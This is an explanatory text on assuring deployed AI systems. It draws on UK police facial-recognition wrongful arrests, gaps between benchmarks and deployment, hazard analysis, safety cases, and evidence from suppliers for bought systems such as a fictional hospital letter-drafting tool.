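# Assurance of deployed AI systems: operator use, social effects and systems bought from suppliers

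## What deployment adds to a model, and what assurance means

AI assurance means gathering evidence that an AI system deserves a stated degree of reliance, and communicating that evidence so that other people can check it. This becomes harder once an organisation puts a system to use, because the results then depend on the staff who read the outputs, the rules they follow and the data the system receives, as well as on the software. It is harder still when the organisation bought the system from someone else and cannot look inside it. Police facial recognition presents both difficulties, and its testing and use are unusually well documented.

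### From a face search to an arrest

In *retrospective facial recognition*, police search a stored image database for a face from earlier footage. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the software finds the face in the picture, turns its features into a numerical template, and scores its similarity to each template in the database. The system then lists the most similar images. Under the procedure in the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023), a trained operator reviews any possible match, and an investigating officer then reviews it again and weighs it with the other evidence.

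In one South Wales case, a member of the public reported a stalker and gave police a picture of the suspect. An officer ran the picture through the force's software, which placed an innocent man 32nd in its list. His score was 37.3%, below the reasonable level of 70%, but the operator still picked him. Officers went to his home, handcuffed and arrested him, searched his property and car, downloaded data from his devices and ran immigration checks on him, although he is British. He had spent about 13 hours in detention when his solicitor asked to see the suspect's picture and saw at once that it showed someone else. These details come from One Pump Court's *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, a notice from the chambers of the man's barrister. The police accepted his offer to settle in November 2025, but a settlement is not a court finding on each point.

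The model is hard to blame for this. The *model* is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, taken by itself, and here its output was a weak score far down a list. A tester who counted only scores above 70% would have recorded no error. The failures were in the *deployed system*, which is the model together with its software, settings, data, operators, procedures and setting of use. The list ran to at least 32 faces, nothing stopped the operator from choosing one far below the 70% level, and the second human check either did not happen or did not work. The effects on people are separate from both. A man who had never used the software was held in custody for about the length of a night, had his car searched and was the subject of an immigration query.

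### Who sees what

A second arrest involved more organisations. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. Wilding and Booth reported in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the match came from an algorithm that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had bought from the German company Cognitec for police use nationally. Cognitec is the *supplier*, the organisation that sells or licenses the system. Thames Valley Police is the *deployer*, the organisation that used the match and answers for that use. The *operator* is the person who sees an output and decides what to do about it. Choudhury is an *affected person*, meaning anyone the system affects, whether or not they use it or know about it. The Home Office doesn't fit any of these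 roles exactly, because it chose the product but other bodies run it.

Each party sees a different part of the system. Cognitec knows how it trained and tested its model, but it does not see which pictures officers submit, which candidates operators pick or whom the police arrest, unless the police pass that on. The force can see all of this but may know little about the training data. The operator sees two faces and a score on a screen, but not why the system gave that score. Choudhury saw the least. According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, he learned only a week later, after filing a complaint, that software had flagged him.

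Thames Valley Police say the arrest was based on the officers' own visual assessment after the match. Choudhury, who wears a beard, says the suspect was clean-shaven and looked ten years younger. Even if the police account is right, the officers were assessing a face that the software had matched, so testing only the algorithm or only the officers' eyesight would not have covered what happened.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and assurance

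The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, and traces the word to accountancy. Evaluation, in the narrow sense, is the measuring, such as running known faces through the search and counting the errors. An audit checks a system or its use against a standard. An auditor could, for example, compare each of a force's searches with the force's own policy on low scores. Certification ends in a formal attestation that something meets set requirements, so that a buyer need not repeat the work. Assurance can draw on all of these and also includes evidence about training, procedures and supervision.

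People use the terms "audit" and "assurance" inconsistently. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow a distinction from accounting, in which an audit verifies the records and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. They describe audits as mostly looking for failures after deployment, while assurance continues throughout a system's life and aims to fix the problems it finds. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" to cover both. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the UK's technology department, also found that terminology differs between sectors and jurisdictions. According to the UK government's introduction, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". A buyer whose supplier offers "an independent AI audit" therefore has to ask what the auditor examined and against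 which standard.

Sources disagree about whether certification would help. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that buyers who cannot tell careful suppliers from careless ones discount every supplier's claims equally, so suppliers gain nothing by being careful. It argues that an outside certificate, awarded for results in use, would let buyers tell them apart. The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council, which advocates such certificates, though the economic reasoning is old and sound. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is more cautious about certifying even the methods that assessors use, because best practice is still forming and a certificate may suggest a consensus that does not exist. It also notes that assessors often cannot get the information they need, including training data and access to models,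 because firms worry about commercial secrets.

### Thresholds, false positives and precision

A *threshold* is the score above which a system reports a match or raises an alert. The *false positive rate* is the share of cases the system flags among those it should not flag. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. People often confuse these two rates, which can differ greatly. The invented numbers below describe *live facial recognition*, in which a camera compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist.

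| | Low threshold | High threshold | High threshold, quieter site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People on the watchlist | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 99,950 | 99,950 | 99,990 |
| Watchlist people flagged | 45 | 35 | 7 |
| Watchlist people missed | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Precision | 18% | 78% | 41% |

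Raising the threshold spares 190 innocent people an encounter with the police but lets ten more wanted people walk by. Testing cannot show whether that trade-off is worthwhile. In the last column, the software is the same but fewer wanted people came past, so precision fell by almost half while the false positive rate did not change. Precision measured at one site is therefore a poor guide to precision at another.

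POST reports figures for the Metropolitan Police in 2024–25, at a threshold of 0.6. Of 2,077 alerts, 2,067 were true, a precision of 99.5%. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, which implies that roughly 3.3 million faces were scanned. Neither rate accounts for wanted people the cameras missed. In retrospective searches, the right face may not be in the database at all. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, so operators doing these searches usually have to reject the candidates the system returns.

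### Why a benchmark score does not carry over

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, run on a model outside the setting where it is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. Moving from the benchmark to the place of use changes the inputs, the surrounding software, the human decisions that follow the output, and the effects outside the task.

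Inputs are the easiest to study. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), AI agents work on engineering tasks using a set of example cases, and researchers score the results on hidden cases. On five of nine tasks whose examples resembled the hidden cases, the development scores were at most 3.1 points higher than the hidden scores. Where the hidden cases tested something new, the gap was wider, reaching 67 to 70 points in some results. The agents had expected hidden scores of 75 to 82 there and got 24 to 33. These are engineering tasks, not products in service, but they suggest that the gap depends on how closely new cases resemble the old ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) gives a reason to expect little resemblance. Once most models score highly on a test, the scores mainly reflect its easy and middling items, while real work includes many unusual ones, such as a blurred doorbell-camera frame in a face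 search.

A component that passes every test alone can still fail when it runs with the surrounding software. *LLM4LLM* (2026) concerns kernels, the small routines that do the arithmetic when a language model runs. One kernel had a fault that made it access memory outside its allotted space. The fault did no harm in a standalone test, where memory was freshly set up, and the kernel failed only after it was integrated into the full program. Such failures are a reason for the rule in *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, that tests must exercise the path by which the parts connect. In police use, that path includes image compression, the size of the database and the length of the candidate list.

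The best numbers on human decisions come from medicine. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a randomised trial of language models as medical assistants for the public. Given complete case descriptions written by doctors, the models alone identified the condition 95% of the time. When people consulted them in conversation, the figure was 34%, no better than for people without a model. Raman and colleagues then dropped the benchmark's assumptions one by one:

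- Patients' own messages in place of the doctors' descriptions took accuracy from 95% to 83%.
- Conversation over several turns took it from 83% to 64%.
- The remaining 30 points, down to 34%, they put down to what happens after the conversation, above all that people and not the model make the final decision.

The split is rough because it comes from one trial, the first two shares depend on the order of the steps, and the last share includes whatever the earlier steps missed. A newer model that asks better questions might recover a good part of the 19 points lost in conversation. A higher benchmark score could hardly make up that loss, since only five points are left to gain.

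People also respond to how software presents its output. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a hiring tool whose ranking decides which applications a busy recruiter reads first. No measure of the model's accuracy would detect that effect. British policing relies heavily on staff checking the software's output. Tests found that the Cognitec facial recognition algorithm, at certain settings, wrongly matches Black and Asian faces far more often than white ones. The UK government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* says that training and manual safeguards protect the public from this bias. That may be true, but showing it requires evidence about the operators.

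Deployment also has effects that the task never included. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) argues that a score supports conclusions only about the response it records. In one of its simulations, prediction ranges contained the true value 95% of the time for the measured response, but 10% of the time for a response the benchmark had left out. In Choudhury's case, for example, his photograph was in the police database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest, in 2021. The new arrest added a second photograph, which he fears will produce further matches, and he must explain his arrests when government clients ask for security clearance.

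Some effects of deployment also make later errors harder to catch. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that the most serious failures weaken the means of correcting errors, though they offer this as a perspective, not a measurement. Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that bias in the technology may have caused his arrest. An officer added that he saw no need to pass the matter on for wider learning because a strategic review was already under way.

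### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still needed. They are inexpensive to run, anyone can repeat them, and they let buyers compare competing products on the same scale before installing any of them. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) credits benchmarks with making standardised comparison possible, although the rest of the paper collects 28 cases of disappointing results. In one, a widely deployed hospital model for detecting sepsis missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong internal validation. But a collection of failures cannot show how often good scores lead to bad deployments, and nobody writes up the many systems that were never used because they scored poorly.

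*The Benchmark Ceiling* observes that what one organisation learns from its own deployment is expensive and does not easily transfer to another, so without shared tests every buyer would pay for the same discoveries. Raman and colleagues accept that benchmarks represent real use well in fields such as coding, where a test can reproduce the working conditions. The faulty routine in *LLM4LLM* suggests that even in coding, benchmarks stop representing real use once the code is integrated. *LLM4LLM* still keeps the isolated test as its first stage because that test screens many candidates quickly.

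A low benchmark score is usually enough for a buyer to reject a model, but a high score only justifies a further test. A face-matching model that fails on sharp, well-lit photographs, for example, is unlikely to do better on street footage. To help decide which further test to run, Raman and colleagues propose a short card for each benchmark. It records who wrote the items, whether the items contain all the necessary information, whether the exchange has one turn or several, whether the model's answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the score measures. The deployer then marks which of these conditions hold on site. Nobody has yet shown that such cards improve deployments, but filling one in for the South Wales search would have taken minutes and would have identified the operator as the one making the final decision.

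## Deciding what has to be shown before the system is relied on

Nobody can test whether a system is safe to use until someone has decided who will use it, for what, on whom and instead of what. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that attention has drifted from the "safe use of AI" towards "safe AI", meaning attempts to make the model itself trustworthy, and that this priority should be reversed. They reason that an analyst can't begin without a specific purpose, because the purpose determines which harms the system could cause. The analyst can then list those harms, estimate their size and work out how dependable the system must be.

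### Describing the setting

Holmes and colleagues call the preparatory work *context specification*. Evaluators interview people in the organisation, run workshops and read its documents. They turn the concerns they find into *constructs*, which are defined, observable properties or outcomes. Holmes and colleagues give the invented example of a publicly owned rail operator that wants software to rank applicants for controller jobs. Its managers ask whether staff will rely on the tool too much, so the construct is over-reliance. The evidence to look for includes how often and in which direction recruiters override the ranking, and whether they read the software's summary before the application. The evaluators record all this in a short document called the context brief.

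For a face search, the brief would start with the purpose. "Identifying suspects" is too broad, because it covers both a burglar on a doorbell camera and a face in the crowd at a demonstration. A tighter version might be "to suggest names, for further enquiry, for people pictured committing burglary or violence". The operators include the investigating officer as well as the person who runs the search, and the brief should record their training, workload and what appears on their screens. The affected people include everyone in the database, anyone who looks like them, and victims who want an offender caught. A separate impact assessment would examine the effects on these people in more depth.

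The decisions that follow a match need their own entry because the harm from a mistake varies so much between them. If the match is wrong, an officer does the man little harm by checking whether he was in prison on the day of the offence, but a great deal by handcuffing him.

Conditions of use cover the pictures, the database, the score below which operators should discard a candidate, and the law. The Home Office lists CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media as sources of pictures, so quality will vary widely. Some forces may have no written rules. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that Police Scotland had no specific policy for retrospective image search, and evaluators in such a force would have to learn the conditions from staff. Holmes and colleagues expect evaluators to need to do this even where written rules exist, because documents seldom mention informal workarounds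 and time pressure. The law also changes. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026) announces new safeguards and an independent watchdog, which a British force would have to include in its brief.

Holmes and colleagues' brief doesn't say what officers would do without the software, and it should. They would circulate the picture among colleagues or publish an appeal, and people who respond to appeals also sometimes name the wrong man. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a requirement based on this kind of comparison: a satellite system for detecting wildfires must raise no more false alarms than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparison as one of the standard ways to argue for safety. Comparing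 error rates can mislead, though, if the new method takes so much less work that officers use it more often. A force that runs ten times as many searches at the old error rate will arrest ten times as many innocent people, so the brief should compare totals as well as rates.

### From a worry to a measurement

Context specification is also the first stage of *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a six-stage process for evaluating AI in use. The paper's running example is a school system whose staff fear that teachers and pupils will let a chatbot do their thinking.

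| Stage | Question | In the schools | Document produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | What do people in this setting expect or fear? | Teachers and pupils may defer to the chatbot | Context brief |
| Identify | What evidence would settle it? | Changes in how teachers review content | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Who takes part in the trial, and how? | Teachers with varied seniority and experience of AI, from several schools | Evaluation execution plan |
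| Compare | What do the observations show about the fear? | How often teachers check AI-written quizzes, set beside pupils' results | Findings synthesis report |
| Learn | Who needs the findings, and in what form? | Staff discuss what to change | Stakeholder insights brief |
| Extend | Do the controls still work as use changes? | Tracking by pupil, class, school and district | Continuous monitoring plan |

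This approach is useful because every number traces back to a worry that somebody voiced. A police force that started from its existing data would probably count searches and matches, but neither count has any bearing on over-reliance. Schwartz and colleagues place the scoring rubrics in the Compare stage, after the trial, but evaluators should write them before the trial, or they may be tempted to choose the rubric that makes the result look good.

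Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the process is slow and expensive compared with an automated test, and that many teams could not sustain it alone. The school example, like the rail example, is an illustration with no results, so neither paper shows that organisations which follow these steps make better decisions. A more important limit for policing is that both methods begin with what people already worry about, so they can miss dangers that arise from combinations nobody has thought of.

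### Looking for unsafe actions

Engineers use *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) to find those combinations. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from accidents in which no component failed. On Washington state's car ferries, for example, one rental company's cars had an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The device would have worked when tested alone, but on board, the ferry's movement caused it to disable the cars, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

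The analysis has four steps. The analyst first names the *losses*, meaning anything of value that the people concerned are unwilling to lose, and the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. Losses need not be physical. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA for AI ethics, counts lost fairness and lost reputation. In a face search the losses might be an innocent person's liberty, a victim's safety, equal treatment between ethnic groups, and public confidence in the police. Three hazards could lead to them:

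- Police treat someone as a suspect without independent grounds.
- Police overlook the real offender.
- Police search images that they should have deleted.

"The algorithm picks the wrong face" is one possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a component so early makes analysts overlook other causes.

In the second step, the analyst draws a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. Senior officers set policy and training, operators submit pictures and pass on candidates, and investigating officers order enquiries and arrests. Reports of a wrongful arrest should go back along the same lines to the operators, the Home Office and the supplier. The diagram makes it easy to spot a missing line, such as the one in Alvi Choudhury's case, where an officer saw no need to pass the error on.

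The third step is to work out when each action in the diagram would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities: someone fails to act, acts when they should not, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or carries on too long. Applying these to a retrospective face search gives at least six unsafe actions.

| Unsafe action | Why it is unsafe | What the algorithm did | Hazard |
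|---|---|---|---|
| Operator submits a blurred picture, or one with several faces | Acts when they should not | Searched for a face it could not match reliably | Suspect without grounds |
| Operator passes on a candidate with a weak score | Acts when they should not | Correctly gave a weak score | Suspect without grounds |
| Operator rejects the right person | Fails to act | Correctly listed the offender | Offender overlooked |
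| Officer makes an arrest before seeking other evidence | Acts too early | May have named the right man, who was only passing by | Suspect without grounds |
| Officer drops other lines of enquiry after a match | Stops too soon | May have named a real visitor to the house, who was not the burglar | Offender overlooked |
| Force keeps images past their deletion date | Carries on too long | Correctly recognised someone whose picture should have gone | Deleted images searched |

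Only the unusable picture makes the algorithm's output doubtful. The other five can happen even when the output is correct, so a more accurate algorithm would not prevent them.

HMICFRS, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported on retrospective facial recognition in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* coverage, inspectors found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, investigators had acted on possible matches without enough other enquiries, and forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. Officers relied too heavily on the results in "a small number of cases", but the rate is unknown.

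The last step looks for causes. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts STPA to AI, includes wrong mental models and missing feedback among them. The inspectors found a wrong mental model among some investigators, who did not know that a search result is intelligence, meaning a lead to follow up, and took it for evidence. Other plausible causes of an early arrest are a screen that labels the top candidate a "match" and a supervisor who wants an arrest by the end of the shift. Each calls for a different remedy. Whatever the cause, reversing the unsafe action gives a rule that an auditor can check: no officer makes an arrest until the file contains evidence from a source other than the face search, which excludes a second look at the same two photographs.

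Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found everything that older methods found, and more, for less money. They advocate the method, however, and a longer list of scenarios is not necessarily complete. In a more modest test, Rismani and colleagues analysed a sepsis warning for premature infants, an automated insulin dose and an image generator, and found that the steps could be applied with some adaptation. The insulin analysis took monthly meetings with two of the researchers for eight months. They also chose projects whose developers would work closely with them, which a force that buys its software may not be able to arrange. STPA does not show which unsafe actions are common, so the force also needs data and a way to relate the data to the decision.

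### Building the argument

An *assurance argument* is a structured set of claims about a system, each tied to evidence and to the doubts that remain. Engineers call an assurance argument about safety a safety case. Habli and colleagues trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and railways followed, as did high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire. A regulator sets the goal, and those who run the plant have to argue, with evidence, that they meet it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that leading AI developers have now included safety cases in their own policies.

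Habli and colleagues' BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument has four parts. The top one is an ethical argument about whether benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. Below it is a system argument about hazards where the system is used. Below that are two model arguments, one for models trained for a single purpose and one for general-purpose models. The requirements for each level depend on the level above. For example, a police force cannot set the error rate a face-search algorithm must achieve until it knows what officers will do with a match. A face search needs only the single-purpose argument, but a hospital that adapts a chatbot to answer patients may need both.

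A small argument for the face search could have this top claim: *when used under the force's rules, the search identifies offenders whom other methods would miss, without exposing innocent people in any ethnic group to more wrongful police action than those methods would.* Six claims would support it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators search usable pictures against images the force may keep | Audit of a random sample of submitted pictures; check of stored images against deletion dates | Blurred pictures in the sample; images overdue for deletion |
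| The algorithm is accurate enough for every group at the force's settings | Independent tests on similar pictures, with results by ethnicity, sex and age | False matches concentrated in one group; a software update since the test |
| Operators reject wrong candidates | Trials with known answers, including searches where the right person is absent | Operators accept lookalikes or weak scores |
| Officers arrest nobody on a match alone | Case files with independent evidence dated before the arrest | Files where the only other evidence is an officer's view of the same photographs |
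| The force finds and corrects its errors | Records that link each search to its outcome | Wrongful arrests that surface only through complaints |
| The search adds identifications, and its total harm is no greater than the alternative's | Comparison with similar cases handled without it | Officers would soon have identified most of the same people anyway |

A supplier's documents may support the claim about the algorithm but can provide little evidence for the other claims. A rule that requires human review is weak evidence for the claim about operators. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that such review is nominal when reviewers lack the time, the evidence or the authority to disagree. An evaluator would have to test directly whether reviewers have all three.

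The tree also depends on the checks catching different mistakes, which none of the six claims states. Suppose the algorithm puts an innocent person at the top of the list in 10% of searches, and operators accept 10% of wrong candidates in a test that uses randomly chosen faces. Multiplying the two suggests that a wrong name gets through in 1% of searches. But the algorithm selects faces because they resemble the suspect, so operators see the wrong candidates that are hardest to reject. If they accept 40% of those, the figure is 4%. These numbers are invented, but a test with random faces will make the error rate look too low, so operators must be tested on candidates that the algorithm has chosen.

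A *defeater* is any reason to doubt the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates *rebutting* defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim false, from *undercutting* ones, which are reasons to doubt it without showing that it is false. An arrest made on a match alone rebuts the claim that officers never make such arrests. An auditor who learns that officers add the "independent evidence" to the file afterwards has an undercutting defeater, because the files no longer support the claim, even if it is true. The force has to respond to the rebutting defeater by changing its officers' behaviour and to the undercutting one by finding better records.

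### How much evidence is enough

Habli and colleagues give the usual rule that the more critical, novel and uncertain the system and its setting are, the more detailed the argument should be. A tool that drafts notes of internal meetings might need one page listing what could go wrong and two weeks in which staff record their corrections, because someone will notice most mistakes and can undo them. A face search that can lead to an arrest needs every branch of the argument tree, with evidence from people who did not build or buy the system.

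The lower the error rate claimed, the more cases an auditor has to examine. If an auditor examines *n* cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, at the usual 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of fewer than one wrongful arrest per 100 matches therefore takes about 300 cases without an error, and a claim of fewer than one per 10,000 takes about 30,000. Even if officers had handled all 81 of Police Scotland's positive matches without error, the true error rate could still be nearly 4%. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the auditor recognises every error and that future cases will resemble past ones.

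A force will therefore run out of cases long before it can support a strong claim by counting. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing is never enough by itself, and that the argument for relying on a system must also explain how it works, how it fails and why a failure would not cause harm. Since nobody can give that explanation for the inside of a trained model, they would treat the model as an untrusted black box and put checks around it. Some checks are simple. In the South Wales case, software that hid every candidate below 70% would have kept the innocent man off the operator's screen. Ordinary software tests can establish that such a filter works without data from thousands of arrests. The filter would also hide some real offenders whose pictures were poor, and the benefit claim would have to account for that.

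### Arguing against one's own case

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that experts disagree about the value of safety cases, and records the worry that "building an argument for safety" rewards motivated reasoning over an honest estimate of risk. This worry has some historical support. Habli and colleagues cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, which showed how a safety case can become mere paperwork. They also acknowledge that robust evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases is lacking, and that industries adopt them because they look sensible.

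*Assurance 2.0* (2020) replies that the search for defeaters should be a documented part of the case, just as a hazard log is part of safety engineering. Competent outside reviewers are a good defence against bias, but they usually arrive near the end, when most decisions are fixed. The method therefore includes counterclaims throughout, and a *counter-case*, which is a complete argument that the top claim is false. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which builds on the same method, adds that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. If a police force called its face search "85% assured", the figure would not show whether the missing 15% was a late training record or a habit of arresting people on weak matches.

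A police force using face search might ask a defence solicitor to argue that the system will lead officers to detain an innocent person within a year. The solicitor would probably first ask for every search in which an operator chose a candidate scoring below 70%. This query takes minutes, but someone trying to show that the system works has little reason to run it.

British policing has already had a challenge of this kind. The UK government gave an assurance that training protects the public from the Cognitec algorithm's bias, and it also asked HMICFRS to inspect. The inspectors then met investigators who did not know what a search result was. This outside finding undercuts the claim about training. It came after the arrests in South Wales and Southampton, which is a reason to look for defeaters before deployment.

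None of this removes the bias. A team can fill its log with weak objections and defeat them all, and the lack of evidence that Habli and colleagues concede applies to this remedy too. A written argument still has an advantage, because an organisation that deploys a system without one is just as inclined to believe in it and leaves outsiders nothing specific to attack. A log of open defeaters also lets decision-makers narrow the claim to what the evidence supports, rather than simply approve or refuse the system. While the inspectors' findings stand, a force could let operators suggest names for enquiry but forbid any arrest until a supervisor has seen independent evidence. The force would then have to show that supervisors actually examine that evidence.

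## Getting evidence about a system bought from a supplier

A police force can audit its own arrests, but it can't show how the face-matching algorithm it bought was trained. Much of the evidence about the algorithm belongs to the supplier, who decides how much to share unless a contract specifies it. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, set out a method for buyers in this position. They wrote it for CETaS, the security research centre at the UK's Alan Turing Institute, after interviewing 28 people from government, industry and academia. They define *third-party AI* as any system designed, developed or deployed at least partly outside the organisation that will use it.

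Systems bought from a supplier are harder to assure for four reasons. The buyer did not see the training, so it doesn't know who collected the data, whether they had the right to, or whether someone tampered with it. One government interviewee called the origin of data the biggest issue. Suppliers also keep trade secrets, and some are reluctant to name their training data because they worry about copyright. The supplier may have built on another company's model and know little more about that model than the buyer does. Any of these companies can also change its part of the system after the buyer has finished testing.

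### Three layers in one hospital product

Suppose a hospital buys DischargeDraft, a fictional tool that reads a patient's record and drafts the letter to the family doctor when the patient goes home. The supplier is a small software company that has never trained a model. DischargeDraft sends the record, with written instructions, to a general-purpose language model that a large developer runs on its own servers. A hospital doctor then corrects the draft and signs it.

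| Layer | What it controls | Evidence it holds | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, the model, its safety filters | Training records, general tests, dates of model changes | Whether a letter matches the patient's record |
| Product supplier | Instructions to the model, choice of model version, the screen doctors use | Tests on sample letters, faults that other hospitals report, logs of each request | How the developer trained the model; what doctors do with drafts |
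| Hospital | Patient records, staff, rules for signing letters | Doctors' corrections, complaints, harm to patients | Most of what happens between sending the record and receiving the draft |

Suppose that letters no longer mention drugs that patients have been told to stop taking. The developer may have replaced the model, the supplier may have shortened its instructions, or the hospital may have redesigned the form on which nurses record medicines. Only the hospital can notice the fault, but it needs dated records from all three layers to find the cause. Good test results from each layer would not rule out such a fault. The kernel in *LLM4LLM* passed its test alone but failed once integrated.

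The hospital may not even learn that something changed. A *silent update* is a change at any layer that nobody reports to the buyer. When a developer withdraws a model altogether, it usually gives a date to its own customers, such as the supplier, rather than to the hospital. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for companies that buy AI, describes a recent case. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gave them 61 days' notice. If a hospital's supplier used that version, the hospital's share of those 61 days would have depended on when the supplier told it.

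A buyer can detect some silent updates by rerunning a fixed set of old cases every week. The set has to be fairly large, because if an update causes a serious omission in one letter in 100, a set of 50 letters has about a 40% chance of showing at least one, and a set of 200 has about an 87% chance. A language model's wording also varies between runs, so whoever compares the letters should look for missing facts and ignore changes in phrasing.

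### The CETaS system card

Powell and Oswald's method centres on a document that the buyer and supplier complete together. They considered three existing kinds. *Model cards*, short descriptions of a model's purpose, training and limits, are familiar to developers, but an interviewee complained that people can simply write down an opinion on them. Existing *system cards* also cover the surrounding software, but the one OpenAI published for GPT-4 was long and had no fixed form, which makes it hard to notice what is missing. Assurance arguments tie claims to evidence best, but they take a lot of work and no two look alike, so a buyer can't easily compare products. Powell and Oswald's own system card borrows from all three and has six parts, with the same headings for every product.

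1. *Summary information* gives the system's name, version and purpose, a contact at each company involved, and the main concerns, for senior managers who will read nothing else.
2. *Mission properties and legal compliance* is for the buyer alone. It covers who will use the system, which uses the buyer forbids, the legal basis, and why the buyer prefers the system to a method without an algorithm.
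3. *The supply chain* needs both sides. They record which organisation ran each stage of development and where the data, hardware, computing power and models came from.
4. *Performance and security* contains the supplier's test results, broken down by group where that matters, with reasons for choosing each measure. The buyer will usually have to add tests of its own, since a supplier cannot fully reproduce the place of use.
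5. *Ethical considerations* explains how the project team dealt with fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy. The supplier has to answer for any stage that it ran.
6. *Iterative requirements* covers staff training, monitoring, ways to report errors, the timetable for the supplier's updates, and the date of the next review.

The people who complete the card must not also assess it. Interviewees suggested a board with technical, legal and ethical expertise to advise one senior officer. The reviewers can visit the supplier, question staff who have security clearance, and ask for independent results from operational use. They reassess the card after an update, a reported error or a change of use. Some interviewees doubted that government has enough people with the right skills. Powell and Oswald also found that approvers may be unwilling to answer for a system that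 nobody fully understands, and they propose that senior managers do so as part of their ordinary responsibility for risk.

The reviewers also need criteria for rejecting a system. Powell and Oswald don't settle what these should be. They ask, for example, whether a supplier's refusal to name its training data should count as a red flag in national security. The answer depends on the use, but a buyer should write down its own grounds for rejection before it reads the supplier's answers, because by then the project probably has a budget and a launch date, which can make it harder to say no.

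The method has other gaps, most of which its creators acknowledge. In a shorter policy brief, *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (2024), Powell and Oswald warn that the process can become a formality if the buyer's scrutiny is weak. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, a summary for a government collection of assurance techniques, notes that the method takes a great deal of expertise and staff time and relies on suppliers who may not want to share what they know. The three worked cases in the full report are hypothetical, and Powell and Oswald's main recommendation is to try the card on real purchases.

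The form's layout also doesn't separate claims from evidence. Powell and Oswald criticise model cards for mixing the two, but their own template has a single column for answers, headed "Evidence", which a supplier could fill with claims. They intended to prevent this with separate guidance on which kinds of evidence are good enough, but left that guidance for later work.

### A completed card with one answer that should fail

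The extract below is for DischargeDraft. The third column is an addition to the CETaS template and records what the hospital's reviewers decided.

| Heading | Answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses (part 2) | Hospital: staff will not use the tool for children or for patients admitted after an overdose. | Accept, once the software blocks both groups |
| Origin of the model (part 3) | Supplier: we use another company's model and fix the version in our settings. The developer does not disclose all its training data. | Accept, and record the doubt |
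| Performance (part 4) | Supplier: the product is 98% accurate in extensive testing with leading hospitals, and a doctor checks every letter. | Fail |
| Updates (part 6) | Supplier: we give 30 days' notice and keep the old version running during that time. | Accept, once the contract includes it |

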